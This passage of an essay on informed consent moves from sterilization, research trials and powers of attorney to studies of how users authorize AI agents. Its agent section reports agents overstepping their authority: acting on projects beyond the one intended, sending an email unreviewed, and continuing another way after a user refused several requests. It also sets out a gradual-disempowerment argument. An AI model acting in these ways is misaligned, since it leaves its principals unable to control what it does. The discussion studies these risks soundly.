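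Reverse mortgages also show how much authority a power of attorney can grant. HUD allows someone with a durable power, the American equivalent of an enduring one, to attend the counselling on the homeowner's behalf. If the homeowner cannot take part adequately, the attorney alone signs the certificate. A woman who signed a general power years earlier, thinking her nephew would pay her bills, may therefore have enabled him to borrow against her house. A good question to ask her before she signed would have been "Could he take out a loan on your home without asking you?"

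### Regret as a yardstick

Researchers could instead wait and ask people whether they regret what they agreed to. People who have lived with a consequence know things about it that no test designer does, and they judge it by their own values.

Sterilization provides some of the best data. About 14% of sterilized women later ask for information about reversal, according to NEJM Clinician. *Poststerilization Regret* (Hillis et al., 1999) followed American women for up to 14 years and estimated that 12.7% would express regret within that time. The figure was 20.3% for women aged 30 or younger when sterilized and 5.9% for older women.

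These numbers are useful for informing future patients, but they are a poor measure of who understood. Changes in marital status are a common reason for regret. A woman may know that the operation is permanent, make a sensible choice at 28, and regret it at 36 because her marriage has ended and she wants a child with someone else. Another may believe that her tubes will grow back, but never discover her mistake because she never wants another baby.

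In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 600 understand that sterilization is permanent and 400 do not. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second come to regret the procedure, treating regret as a sign of misunderstanding would miss 320 of the 400 women who misunderstood. It would also wrongly include 60 women who had understood, or 43% of all those with regrets.

People also adapt to bad choices. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (Elizabeth Harman, 2009) discusses a teenager deciding whether to have a baby now or wait. If she has the baby, she will love that particular child and be glad she did not wait, but this does not show that having a child at her age was a good decision. Hao, the father who had not imagined how hard his daughter's transfusions would be, also did not regret joining the trial. His lack of regret reflects how he values his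 daughter's life and is no measure of how well he had foreseen the consequences.

The Decision Regret Scale (Brehaut and colleagues, 2003), the usual questionnaire for measuring regret, does not separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. Its five statements include "It was the right decision" and "The choice did me a lot of harm". A patient who suffers a rare complication after a careful decision can agree with both.

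Regret is least useful for the fourth kind of irreversibility, because the people whose delegation has gone worst may be the least able to report it. A donor with advanced dementia, for example, may express no regret while her attorney is emptying her account.

Measuring surprise would be more informative. Before the decision, an interviewer could record what the person expects an ordinary month to look like, and a year later ask what turned out differently. Hao would have described the needles and the lost time. The earlier record is essential because people often misremember their expectations once they know the outcome. Surprise still has to be compared with what the person could have known, since nobody can foresee a new war or a sudden divorce.

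### Experiences nobody can grasp beforehand

Some philosophers would doubt that even an excellent interview could get Hao to grasp what lay ahead. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that the usual way of thinking about decisions fails for certain choices. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches you something you could not have learned without having it, such as what it is like to see colour. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what you care about, and having a first child is often transformative in both ways.

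The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally in the standard way, you assign a value to each possible outcome, weigh it by its probability and pick the option with the best total.
2. For some choices, much of an outcome's value lies in what living with it would be like for you.
3. If the experience is of a wholly new kind, you cannot know what it would be like.
4. You therefore cannot assign the value that the standard method needs.

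Personal transformation adds a further problem. Even if you could foresee how satisfied you would be afterwards, your preferences would have changed by then, and it is unclear why those later preferences should decide your choice now. Paul suggests choosing instead based on whether you want to discover what the new life, and the new you, would be like.

If this is right, every patient would fail a consent test that required knowing what such a life would feel like. But critics have challenged several parts of the argument.

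Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that you can know how good something will be without knowing what it is like. People who have never broken a leg, for example, know enough to avoid it. In less obvious cases, other people's reports can provide this knowledge. Paul answers that an average of such reports may not apply to you, and that relying on it for the most personal decisions means giving up your own point of view. The first objection concerns the quality of the evidence, which better studies can improve. The second carries more weight with people who think an important choice has to come from imagining one's own future.

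Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015), proposes treating uncertainty about your own values like any other uncertainty. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that a new life would be worth 10 to you and a 40% chance that it would be worth −5. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, which you can compare with the value of your current life. You can do this calculation without knowing what the experience is like, but you need reasonable probabilities, and for rare experiences there may be little to base them on.

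Paul's argument also applies to fewer medical decisions than it may seem to. The women in the trial by Borrero and colleagues already had two children on average, so they knew what having a child was like. They could not know whether their lives would change so that they wanted another, but studies of other women provide some evidence about that. The argument applies more strongly to a childless woman considering sterilization, or to someone imagining life with advanced dementia.

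Much remains testable even for transformative experiences. An interviewer can ask whether the change is permanent, how much daily care it will involve and what it will cost. Whether the patient knows the limits of her own foresight is also testable. Two women might answer the question "Could you come to want another child?" like this:

- "No. I know myself."
- "I can't imagine it, but my sister couldn't either, and she changed her mind at 35. I still want the operation."

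The second woman has recognized that she may feel differently in the future, and has decided anyway. The first may be right that she will not regret the operation, since most sterilized women do not, so her confidence is no reason to refuse her. The interviewer could ask her how many out of 100 women like her later regret it, and why she thinks she will not be one of them.

As with the cancer patients who expected to beat the odds, overconfidence is easier to detect in a group than in one person. If 1,000 women each put their own chance of regret at 1% and about 130 come to regret the operation, the group was badly overconfident.

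A donor who realizes she may one day be unable to tell whether her attorney is honest can appoint two attorneys who must act together, or require yearly accounts to be sent to someone outside the family. An interviewer can ask what she has arranged for the time when she can no longer check on her attorney. "Nothing, I trust him completely" may be a reasonable answer if she understands that by then nobody else may be checking either.

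## How much understanding valid consent requires

A certificate provider who hears "Nothing, I trust him completely" still has to decide whether to sign. Good questions can reveal what a person understands, but judging whether she understands enough requires a standard. Philosophers disagree about that standard, most clearly when someone was told everything but got one important thing wrong.

Suppose Daniel, a bus driver with epilepsy, is about to join a trial of a new drug. His doctor explains clearly that the drug damages the sight of about one in ten people who take it, and that the damage is permanent. Daniel understands everything else but thinks his sight would recover if he stopped taking the drug. He signs the form, and nobody notices the mistake.

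### Whether Daniel's consent is valid

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, require *substantial understanding*. They chose "substantial" rather than "full" because they reject the idea that true informed consent is never possible. In a later chapter of their book, *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, they say a patient must understand both that he is authorizing something and what he is authorizing. Disclosure matters only as a means to this understanding, so a surgeon who needs an operation she often performs could give informed consent without being told anything about it.

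On one reading of their view, Daniel must understand every fact about the trial that he would consider relevant to his decision. Permanent loss of sight is plainly relevant to a bus driver, so his consent falls short of this standard even though the doctor did nothing wrong. The law may still accept his consent. Faden and Beauchamp describe a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, whether or not the patient did.

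Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2003 that a participant's consent can be valid without this much comprehension. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Many participants misunderstand what researchers tell them, so strictly enforcing a comprehension requirement would put valuable research at risk.
2. A requirement with such a high moral cost needs a strong justification.
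3. The likeliest justification is that comprehension lets people protect their own interests.
4. In some trials, those interests are already safe. An independent committee has approved the trial, it is past the first phase of testing, and its benefits to the participant alone outweigh its risks.
5. A competent adult who freely joins such a trial after proper disclosure therefore gives valid consent, even if she misjudges the risks and benefits.

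Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, adds that researchers should try to make people understand, but that failing to do so does not always invalidate the consent. Sreenivasan argues that people usually mistake this ethical aspiration for a minimum standard.

If Daniel's trial meets the conditions in step 4, his consent is valid. Bromwich replies that hardly any trials meet them. Most add blood tests, scans or biopsies that carry some risk and don't benefit the participant, who could often get similar treatment without them. Daniel's case also suggests that a committee can judge whether the drug's likely medical benefits justify its risks for people with epilepsy, but not how much losing his job would matter to him.

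Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, completely separate the disclosure requirement from the understanding requirement, using two cases. In both, a participant knows about risks A and B of a drug and knows that there may be others. In the first case, nobody has yet discovered risk C. In the second, the researcher knows about C and hides it. The participant understands the same things in both cases, but only the second consent seems invalid, so the problem must be that the researcher hid C rather than that the participant didn't know about it.

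They conclude that disclosure exists to stop researchers from controlling people's decisions by withholding information. A researcher must disclose whatever she knows, has reason to think relevant, and judges that the participant would reasonably expect to hear. The participant needs to understand only that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. A patient who says yes because he mishears a request to draw blood as a question about traffic has not consented. But Daniel knows that he is agreeing to take an experimental drug, so his consent is valid.

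Millum and Bromwich discuss Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a risky trial of a brain implant. They agree that enrolling him seems wrong, because researchers have a duty, beyond obtaining valid consent, to help people decide well. In their view, this duty becomes more demanding as the stakes rise, and a case like Billy's shows that researchers should sometimes test understanding.

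Their distinction between an act and its risks is hardest to apply when the consequence is the purpose of the act. A woman who thinks her sterilization will wear off still knows that the surgeon will cut her tubes. Her consent is valid if the cutting is what she is permitting, but if she is permitting the surgeon to end her fertility, she has not understood what she is permitting.

In practice, all three positions give researchers good reason to look for Daniel's mistake and correct it. They differ mainly over what to do if he still has it wrong after several explanations. Critics of the comprehension requirement also tend to keep a short list of things participants should know. Kaye (2020), in *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research*, argues that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid consent, but still wants participants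 to know that the trial is an experiment, that it addresses something uncertain, and that it may not help them.

### Higher standards for graver choices

Many ethicists think that a patient needs greater ability to understand and reason about a grave choice than about a trivial one. The English court in *Re T* (1992) held that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." A patient choosing between two similar antibiotics might need only a rough idea of the difference, while one refusing life support would need to show much greater understanding.

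Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, found 41 publications that argued for or against requiring a higher standard of capacity for riskier decisions, 22 of them in favour. Some supporters argue that as the danger rises, letting an incompetent patient harm herself becomes worse relative to overruling a competent one, so the standard should rise too.

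Critics object that requiring more understanding for riskier choices lets the assessor's opinion of the choice decide who counts as competent. Suppose a doctor recommends an operation. If the patient agrees, the doctor sees little danger and requires little understanding, but if she refuses, he sees great danger and requires more. She could then count as competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it, even though her understanding is the same in both cases.

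Fogal and Schwan, in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, illustrate the problem with two invented patients. Hansel and Gretel each have an infected toe, and each refuses amputation partly because of paranoia. They understand and reason equally well. Another infection would probably kill Hansel, but doctors could treat one in Gretel. Fogal and Schwan think doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal, but they object to calling only Hansel incapable, because his thinking is no worse than hers. The doctors' actual reason for overruling him is that it is for his own good.

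Twelve of the publications in the review by Berens and Kim support a different version, in which the standard stays the same but a more serious choice requires stronger evidence that the patient meets it. Some writers doubt that this makes a practical difference. It may not when the assessment is a single quiz, because the only way to be surer is to raise the pass mark. But if the assessor can ask more questions or bring in a colleague, a patient who understands can provide stronger evidence without having to know more.

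Assessors could also set the level of scrutiny according to the size and permanence of the possible harms, before they learn what the patient has decided. This would limit the influence of their own preferences. But it would also mean examining someone who accepts a life-saving operation as closely as someone who refuses it, which many supporters of the risk-sensitive view would consider a waste of time.

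### A panel that changed its mind

A biobank stores blood samples and health information for future research. *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"* (Beskow and Weinfurt, 2019) describes a panel of ethicists, biobank experts, research participants and others who tried to agree on what a person must grasp before joining one. After three rounds, they had a short list of points that at least 70% of the panel considered essential.

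The researchers turned the list into a quiz and gave it to a national sample of American adults. Anyone who missed a question reread that part of the consent form and answered another question on the same topic. About a third of people still failed to get the perfect score required to pass.

The researchers then showed the panel how many people had failed each question and asked what should happen to those people. For several points, more than 30% of the panel now said that people who got them wrong should still be able to join, so the panel no longer had a consensus on those points. Beskow and Weinfurt interviewed about half of the panel and quoted arguments on both sides.

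| Point | For letting people join without it | For insisting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the biobank | None quoted | Without it, people don't know what they are joining |
| Blood draw | The risk is small | Nobody should put a needle into someone who doesn't expect it |
| Withdrawal | Knowing that you can leave is enough, even if you don't know that some samples cannot be returned | Enrolling someone who doesn't know she can leave defeats the purpose of consent |
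| Privacy risks | Biobanks have strong safeguards | Some people join because they expect absolute privacy |
| Personal benefit | There is hardly any to know about | People feel betrayed when an expected benefit never comes |
| Whom to contact | The details are in print | People should know that somebody is responsible for the project |
| US law on genetic discrimination | It is on the form only because the rules require it | None quoted |

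The argument that people need not know the limits on withdrawal when they consent has a weakness. The panelist who made it expected staff to explain those limits to anyone who asked to leave, but by then researchers may already have used the samples, and it would be too late for the person to act on the information.

More than three quarters of those interviewed wanted some minimum level of understanding. Yet about half of all interviewees, including about a third of those who wanted a minimum, would enrol people who fell below it. Some did not want to override a willing adult, while others pointed to the low risk or to the biobank's other safeguards. All of them thought understanding mattered more in a late-stage cancer drug trial, but nearly all kept their view on whether to turn people away.

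Millum and Bromwich take the panel's reluctance as support for their own view, since people who failed the quiz probably still knew what they were permitting. But the panel may have been reluctant because it found excluding people unpleasant. The failure rate alone cannot show that a point is inessential, because valid consent may require understanding a fact that many people miss. A panel could avoid some of this confusion by asking at the start whether it would turn away someone who still got the point wrong after two good explanations.

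### How a cut-off trades one error for another

Even if a panel agreed on what people must grasp, it would still have to choose a pass mark for an imperfect test. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people taking a ten-question test, 700 understand the decision and 300 do not. With a pass mark of seven, 95% of those who understand pass, but so do 40% of those who don't. Raising the pass mark to nine lowers these figures to 80% and 10%.

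| | Pass mark of 7 | Pass mark of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly failed (understand but fail) | 35 | 140 |
| Wrongly passed (do not understand but pass) | 120 | 30 |
| Total harm if both errors are equally bad | 155 | 170 |
| Total harm if a wrong pass is five times as bad | 635 | 290 |
| Total harm if a wrong failure is five times as bad | 295 | 730 |

Raising the pass mark from seven to nine prevents 90 wrong passes and causes 105 wrong failures, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong pass is more than about 1.17 times as bad as a wrong failure (105 / 90).

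Faden and Beauchamp propose comparing consent rules in a similar way. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more truly informed consents, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer uninformed ones. This comparison cannot settle the choice between pass marks, because a higher mark accepts fewer uninformed consents but rejects more informed ones, and someone has to judge how bad each error is.

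A serious decision does not always call for a high pass mark on a test of understanding, because wrongly failing someone can also harm them. Passing a healthy volunteer who misunderstands a dangerous trial could lead to her death, while failing her would do her little harm. But wrongly failing a woman who wants to be sterilized may lead to a pregnancy she was trying to avoid. The harm also depends on what happens to people who fail. A high mark does little harm if they only have another ten-minute conversation, but it may be unacceptable if they are excluded.

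A pass mark that suits one group may not suit another. If 900 of the 1,000 people understood, raising the mark from seven to nine would prevent only 30 wrong passes and cause 135 wrong failures. The change would be justified only if a wrong pass were more than 4.5 times as bad as a wrong failure.

### Averages and must-pass questions

Suppose two women each answer nine out of ten questions about sterilization correctly. One has forgotten the clinic's opening hours, and the other thinks the operation is temporary. Their scores are the same, but the second woman's nine correct answers are not enough for valid consent.

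The alternative is to make some questions *must-pass*, so that anyone who gets one wrong fails whatever her total. This protects against the second woman's mistake, but it can let a single lucky or careless answer decide the result, a risk that averaging over many answers reduces. If people who understand a point still slip on 5% of questions, only about 60% of them would get through ten must-pass questions (0.95^10), compared with 86% for three. The list of must-pass questions should therefore be short.

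If people could try again with a different question, most of those who understood but made a careless mistake would pass. A second attempt would also help people who guess, so must-pass questions should ask people to explain their answer or say what would happen in a new case.

Valid consent requires understanding a point if misunderstanding it could change the decision and the mistake could not be corrected in time. For sterilization, permanence meets both conditions, while the clinic's opening hours meet neither. Questions about other points need no pass mark, since the doctor can explain again whatever the person got wrong.

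A fixed list will still miss facts that matter only to some people. One member of the biobank panel called such facts "deal-breakers", and an interviewer can ask about them directly. If the doctor had asked Daniel, "What would make you say no to this trial?" he might have answered, "Anything that stopped me driving for good." She could then have asked what would happen if the drug damaged his sight and he stopped taking it. His answer, "It would come back," would have exposed the mistake before he signed.

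## What people understand about the AI agents they authorize

Daniel's doctor could have asked him what would make him refuse, but someone who connects her email account to an AI agent usually just clicks a button on a screen, with no one to ask her that. Researchers have started to ask such users what they want from agents, how much they trust them and which actions they would allow. But studies have rarely tested whether people know what an agent will do with the access they give it.

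### What people hand over

By December 2026, people could hand everyday errands to commercial agents. Prayoga (2026), in *OpenAI Perluas Akses Agen AI Dots ke Pengguna ChatGPT Plus*, reports that OpenAI has extended its personal agents, called "dots", to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who can use them to shop and manage email. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system, at first only for US subscribers on the Pro plan, that lets the agents buy things without seeing the user's card details. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user still checks the items and the total, picks a card and approves each purchase with something like a fingerprint scan, but that OpenAI eventually wants the agents to have more control. OpenAI also lets people choose which tools and data a workplace agent can reach, and whether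 it must ask before it edits a spreadsheet, sends an email or adds a calendar event.

Approving a single purchase is like consenting to one operation, whereas connecting an inbox is more like signing a power of attorney.

Some people never get the chance to authorize the AI system that acts on them. Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that software may classify a patient's chest X-ray in Tanzania's tuberculosis screening without a human reading it, and that nobody tells the patient. They rely on published accounts of such programmes and did not interview patients. If they are right, these patients have not consented to the software's use, so a comprehension test cannot be used to assess their consent.

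### Approving what an agent proposes

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond them. Participants used one of three designs:

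- They approved or refused every action.
- An AI model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven extra ones, to the participant.
- They set rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The table shows how often participants said yes when a prompt asked them about one of the extra actions.

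| Extra action | Approving every action | AI model first | Own rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
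| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules stopped only 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60% of those who approved every action and 54% of those who had the AI model. Their rules decided few actions in advance, because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 on the spot, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan recruited more people for the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups are not perfectly comparable. The last column also leaves out anyone whose rule had already allowed or blocked the action.

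An approval does not prove that someone misunderstood. The prompts described each action in plain words, and a traveller may be glad that the agent phoned the airport even though she never asked it to. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how they would want an agent to handle some of these actions. In two of the three designs, what happened matched those preferences about 75% of the time. This figure measures how often people got what they wanted, which is different from how often the agent did what they expected. Participants reported feeling highly in control in all three designs, including the one that let most of the extra actions through.

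An overall approval rate is even less informative. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 93% of its permission requests. Whether that is careless depends on how many of the requests should have been approved. Suppose that 93 of every 100 are sensible. A perfect judge would approve 93%, and so would someone who refused seven at random, but the second person would usually approve six or seven of the seven bad requests. The consent quiz on which a patient can do well by agreeing with everything has a similar problem. Yan's method avoids it by including actions that went beyond the task. In the group asked to approve each action, people approved about 73% of all prompts, compared with the 61% they would have approved if they had allowed only the necessary actions.

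Some approval prompts contain little information about what the user is authorizing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and counts the user's review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. A user could read that request carefully and still not know what she was authorizing. The paper covers only reports of trouble, so it can't be used to estimate how often approval works well.

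### Confidence among people who use agents at work

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how agents behave, and only one person reported no understanding. But almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, even though people who build software might be expected to understand agents better than most. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me." The two groups were different people, but the gap is consistent with the consent studies, in which people tend to rate their understanding higher than their explanations justify.

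The survey also found that 62.6% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. At least a third of respondents must therefore have said both that they fully understood agents and that they had such doubts. The two answers are compatible, because someone who knows agents well also knows that an agent's reports can be wrong.

Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and nobody observed the respondents at work.

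Two practitioners described in the interviews learned what their decisions meant only after an agent had acted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. The permission covered those projects, although the practitioner had meant to allow changes to only one. The other practitioner refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

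### Trust and "delegation regret"

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied people's first use of an unfamiliar agent. Twenty computer science undergraduates completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, change files and send messages. After each task, they gave ratings from 1 to 5 on several scales.

When asked to write to a professor, the agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. Average trust was 3.10 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. The students' wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for this task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others. Checking which file to submit for a grade had higher stakes, but the students were much less worried about it. This is probably because the agent only gave an answer and didn't submit anything, though the tasks differ in too many ways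 to be sure.

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction *delegation regret*, regret that the agent went beyond what they would have authorized, even when it did the job well. All 20 students mentioned that the email had gone out without a check. One had told the agent to send it but still thought "there should exist a guardrail". That student knew what the instruction meant and wanted a chance to reconsider, so the objection was about control.

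The evidence for regret is weaker than the name suggests. The researchers inferred regret from students' answers about the most confusing or risky part of each task, a question that invites complaints. Students also rated the email task least successful, so some of their discomfort may have been about the email itself.

Surprise reveals more about understanding than regret does. When students in the study asked for a two-day schedule, the agent also saved a file to their folder, and eight of the 20 said this surprised them. If asked beforehand what the agent would do on their computer, those eight would probably not have mentioned the file. The students rated how well they had understood beforehand what the agent would do, but they gave that rating after seeing the result.

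### Preferences about what to delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would give to an AI system. Each person judged nine of 45 invented scenarios. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), the average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication and 1.51 for mental health. Each additional point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with a delegation rating about half a point higher. Once the researchers had allowed for trust and other factors, privacy concerns were not associated with how much people would delegate.

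The main question began, "If an AI system could do this task for you completely". People were therefore describing what they would want from a system that works, and their answers are weak evidence of what they expect from the agents they can buy. Communication came near the top of the list, although email was the task that most troubled the students with OpenClaw. The two groups judged different tasks, so this may be a coincidence. Or people may be happy to delegate their messages until they see an agent send one without them. Researchers could test this by asking the same people before and after an agent has sent something in their name.

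### An agent that speaks for a patient

Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, studied a much more serious delegation. In four workshops, 15 people aged 40 or over set up an AI agent to decide whether they should receive CPR, the attempt to restart a stopped heart, if they could no longer speak for themselves. They told the agent what they valued and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they made their own choice, read the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed.

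Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. In nine of those 65, the participant had first chosen the opposite and switched after reading the agent's reasons. The agent had matched participants' own first choices in only 56 cases, or 75%, and with two options it would have matched about half by chance.

The lower figure matters more for a proxy, because an unconscious patient cannot be persuaded to change their mind. Some of the nine may have reached a wiser decision on reflection. But in that case the agent was helping to form the wishes it was supposed to carry out, and a high rate of agreement would partly reflect how persuasive it was. Human proxies also misrepresent patients' wishes, in about a third of cases according to evidence cited by Sim and colleagues, but that figure comes from different situations and is not a fair comparison.

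### Checking people's predictions

These studies measured approvals, confidence, trust, preferences and agreement. No participant predicted what the agent would do and then found out whether the prediction was right. Even in the CPR workshops, participants stated their own choice but did not guess the agent's.

Researchers have tested how well people predict the behaviour of simpler systems. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), people whose idea of how an algorithm worked completely matched the real rule predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy. Forming the right idea was harder. Of the people shown algorithms of the kind described in the title as "available, compact, and aligned", 61% formed an idea that matched highly or completely, compared with under 1% of those shown other kinds.

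Many participants also predicted well even though their idea was partly or wholly mistaken. A user may likewise expect her agent to ignore an invoice because it has identified the sender as a fraud, when in fact it ignores all invoices from new addresses. She will be right until a genuine new supplier sends her an invoice. A good set of questions must include cases where the most likely wrong idea gives a different answer from the right one.

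*Neural Transparency* (2025) comes closer to the situation of someone instructing an agent. In this study, 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions rose and fell with the measured traits, but were significantly too high or too low for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. The researchers measured the traits from activity inside the model, so the study does not show how well people would have predicted what the chatbot wrote, let alone what an agent would do with their files.

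### Forecasting one's own reliance

People who authorize an AI agent may also misjudge how their own habits will change. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group whether they would prefer to do simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, alone or with AI. This group chose AI for 33% of the tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot on the page and used it for 47% of them. On the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

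Yu and colleagues treat the first group's answers as predictions, but the question was about preferences. Someone may prefer to do her own arithmetic and still know that she will use a chatbot placed under the answer box. Because the groups were separate, the results also cannot show how far any individual misjudged herself.

The findings on time are stronger evidence of a mistaken forecast, because people did estimate how long the tasks would take. They expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds, but it saved only 7.5. On the easy tasks, it made people about ten seconds slower.

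In another experiment, people who had to use AI for two tasks then chose it for 44.5% of the next two, while people who had done the first two alone chose it for 27.7%. If each use makes the next more likely, reliance could keep growing. But the researchers measured only those two later choices, in the same session, which is too short to tell whether the habit would grow or fade.

Loss of skill is even harder to study. Some of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) said that depending on chatbots had weakened their abilities and their confidence. They were looking back, so their accounts do not show whether their skills had declined or whether they had expected this. To find out, researchers would need to test people's skills when they start using an agent and ask them to predict how those skills will change, then test the same people a year later without the agent.

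### Effects that no single principal causes

Even a principal who predicted her own agent perfectly could miss what happens when millions of people delegate in the same way. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues set out this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments, businesses and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences.
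2. AI systems become able to do more and more of what people do, at lower cost, and competition pushes each organization to use them.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to look after them, and people lose bargaining tools such as strikes.
4. Losses in one area speed up losses in others. A company that earns its money with few workers, for example, can spend some of it on influencing laws and public opinion.
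5. People could therefore lose most of their influence, perhaps for good, without any AI system seizing power and without anyone having chosen that result.

Sensible choices can add up in this way. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 small firms each employ a bookkeeper, and the local college trains new ones. An owner who switches to an AI agent saves money and can cancel it at a month's notice, so her decision looks easy to undo. After 950 owners have switched, the college closes its course for lack of students. An owner who then wants a human bookkeeper again cannot find one, even though she can still cancel the agent as easily as before.

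The main objection is that people with capable agents would use them to protect their influence. A faithful agent could warn its principal about the trend and help her organize against it, and voters could still tax or regulate the companies that gained most. On this view, delegation itself is harmless. The danger comes from agents that don't do what their principals want, or from a few people controlling most of the agents.

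The objection is persuasive where people can act together, for instance by passing a law, but weaker where they compete. The owner who foresees the end of the college course still saves money by switching, and holding out alone wouldn't keep the course open. An agent that faithfully served her business might well advise her to switch. The experiments studied individual users, so they can't help predict how often people would manage to act together politically.

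The example shows that people may score differently on questions about their own affairs than on questions about shared effects. The owner might know exactly what the agent can do to her accounts, which payments she could not recover and what leaving would cost, yet never have considered what would happen if every firm did the same. Her choice would not show whether she had considered this, because an owner who foresaw it all could reasonably make the same choice.

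Her consent would normally still be valid if she missed the shared effect, because she is authorizing work on her own books and has no power to authorize the town's future. The same is true of the other 999 owners. All 1,000 could pass a demanding test of what they had agreed to, and the town would still lose its bookkeepers without anyone having agreed to that. Preventing it would take a joint decision, such as paying to keep the college course open.

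## A test of a principal's grasp of delegation to AI

Nobody seems to have built a test that would show each of the 1,000 owners whether she understands what she herself is handing over. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed 24 publications on measuring people's competence with AI, in a search that ran to August 2026. None contained a validated test for individuals that covers the full set of skills needed to control an agent. Those skills include granting no more access than a task requires, noticing when new facts have made an approved plan obsolete, and checking an agent's claim that it has finished.

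In Verí's summary of the instruments, 17 of the 20 rows have "None" under operating agents. The exceptions are a measure of teamwork in a game, a scenario task for US Navy robotics training, and a questionnaire for university teachers with a single item about customizing an agent. The search was targeted and could have missed something.

An owner's self-rating can't replace a test. Verí pooled three comparisons of people's self-rated and tested knowledge of AI and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three came from one research programme, so the figure is rough, but it gives no reason to accept a confident owner's claim to understand AI.

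Some newer proposals measure other aspects of delegation, though they sound closer to what is needed. *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) outlines a "user Delegation Quality Index" for how well a delegation is designed, which has not yet been validated. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) uses a five-level scale for how much of a decision a person keeps, but someone could choose any level without understanding that choice. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026) offers a plausible reason for the gap: the usual frameworks for AI literacy date from systems that respond to people, whereas agents take actions, most of which users never see.

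What follows is therefore a proposal, built from the evidence on consent tests. Nobody has tried it on real owners.

### The shop and the document

Ruth owns a lamp shop and is about to give an AI agent authority over its email, purchasing and supplier contracts for a year. The authorization fits on one page:

- The agent may read, send and delete email in the shop's account.
- It may place orders of up to $2,000 each without asking.
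- It may agree to supplier contracts of any length, as long as each order under them is within that limit.
- Ruth can switch the agent off at any time, but existing orders and contracts stay in force.

An interviewer asks the principal five questions while she has the page in front of her, so that forgetting a line doesn't lower her score. Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points, as in the MacArthur interviews.

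| Kind of grasp | Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | "What is the largest order the agent can place without asking you: $200, $2,000 or $20,000?" | "$200." (0) | "$2,000." (2) |
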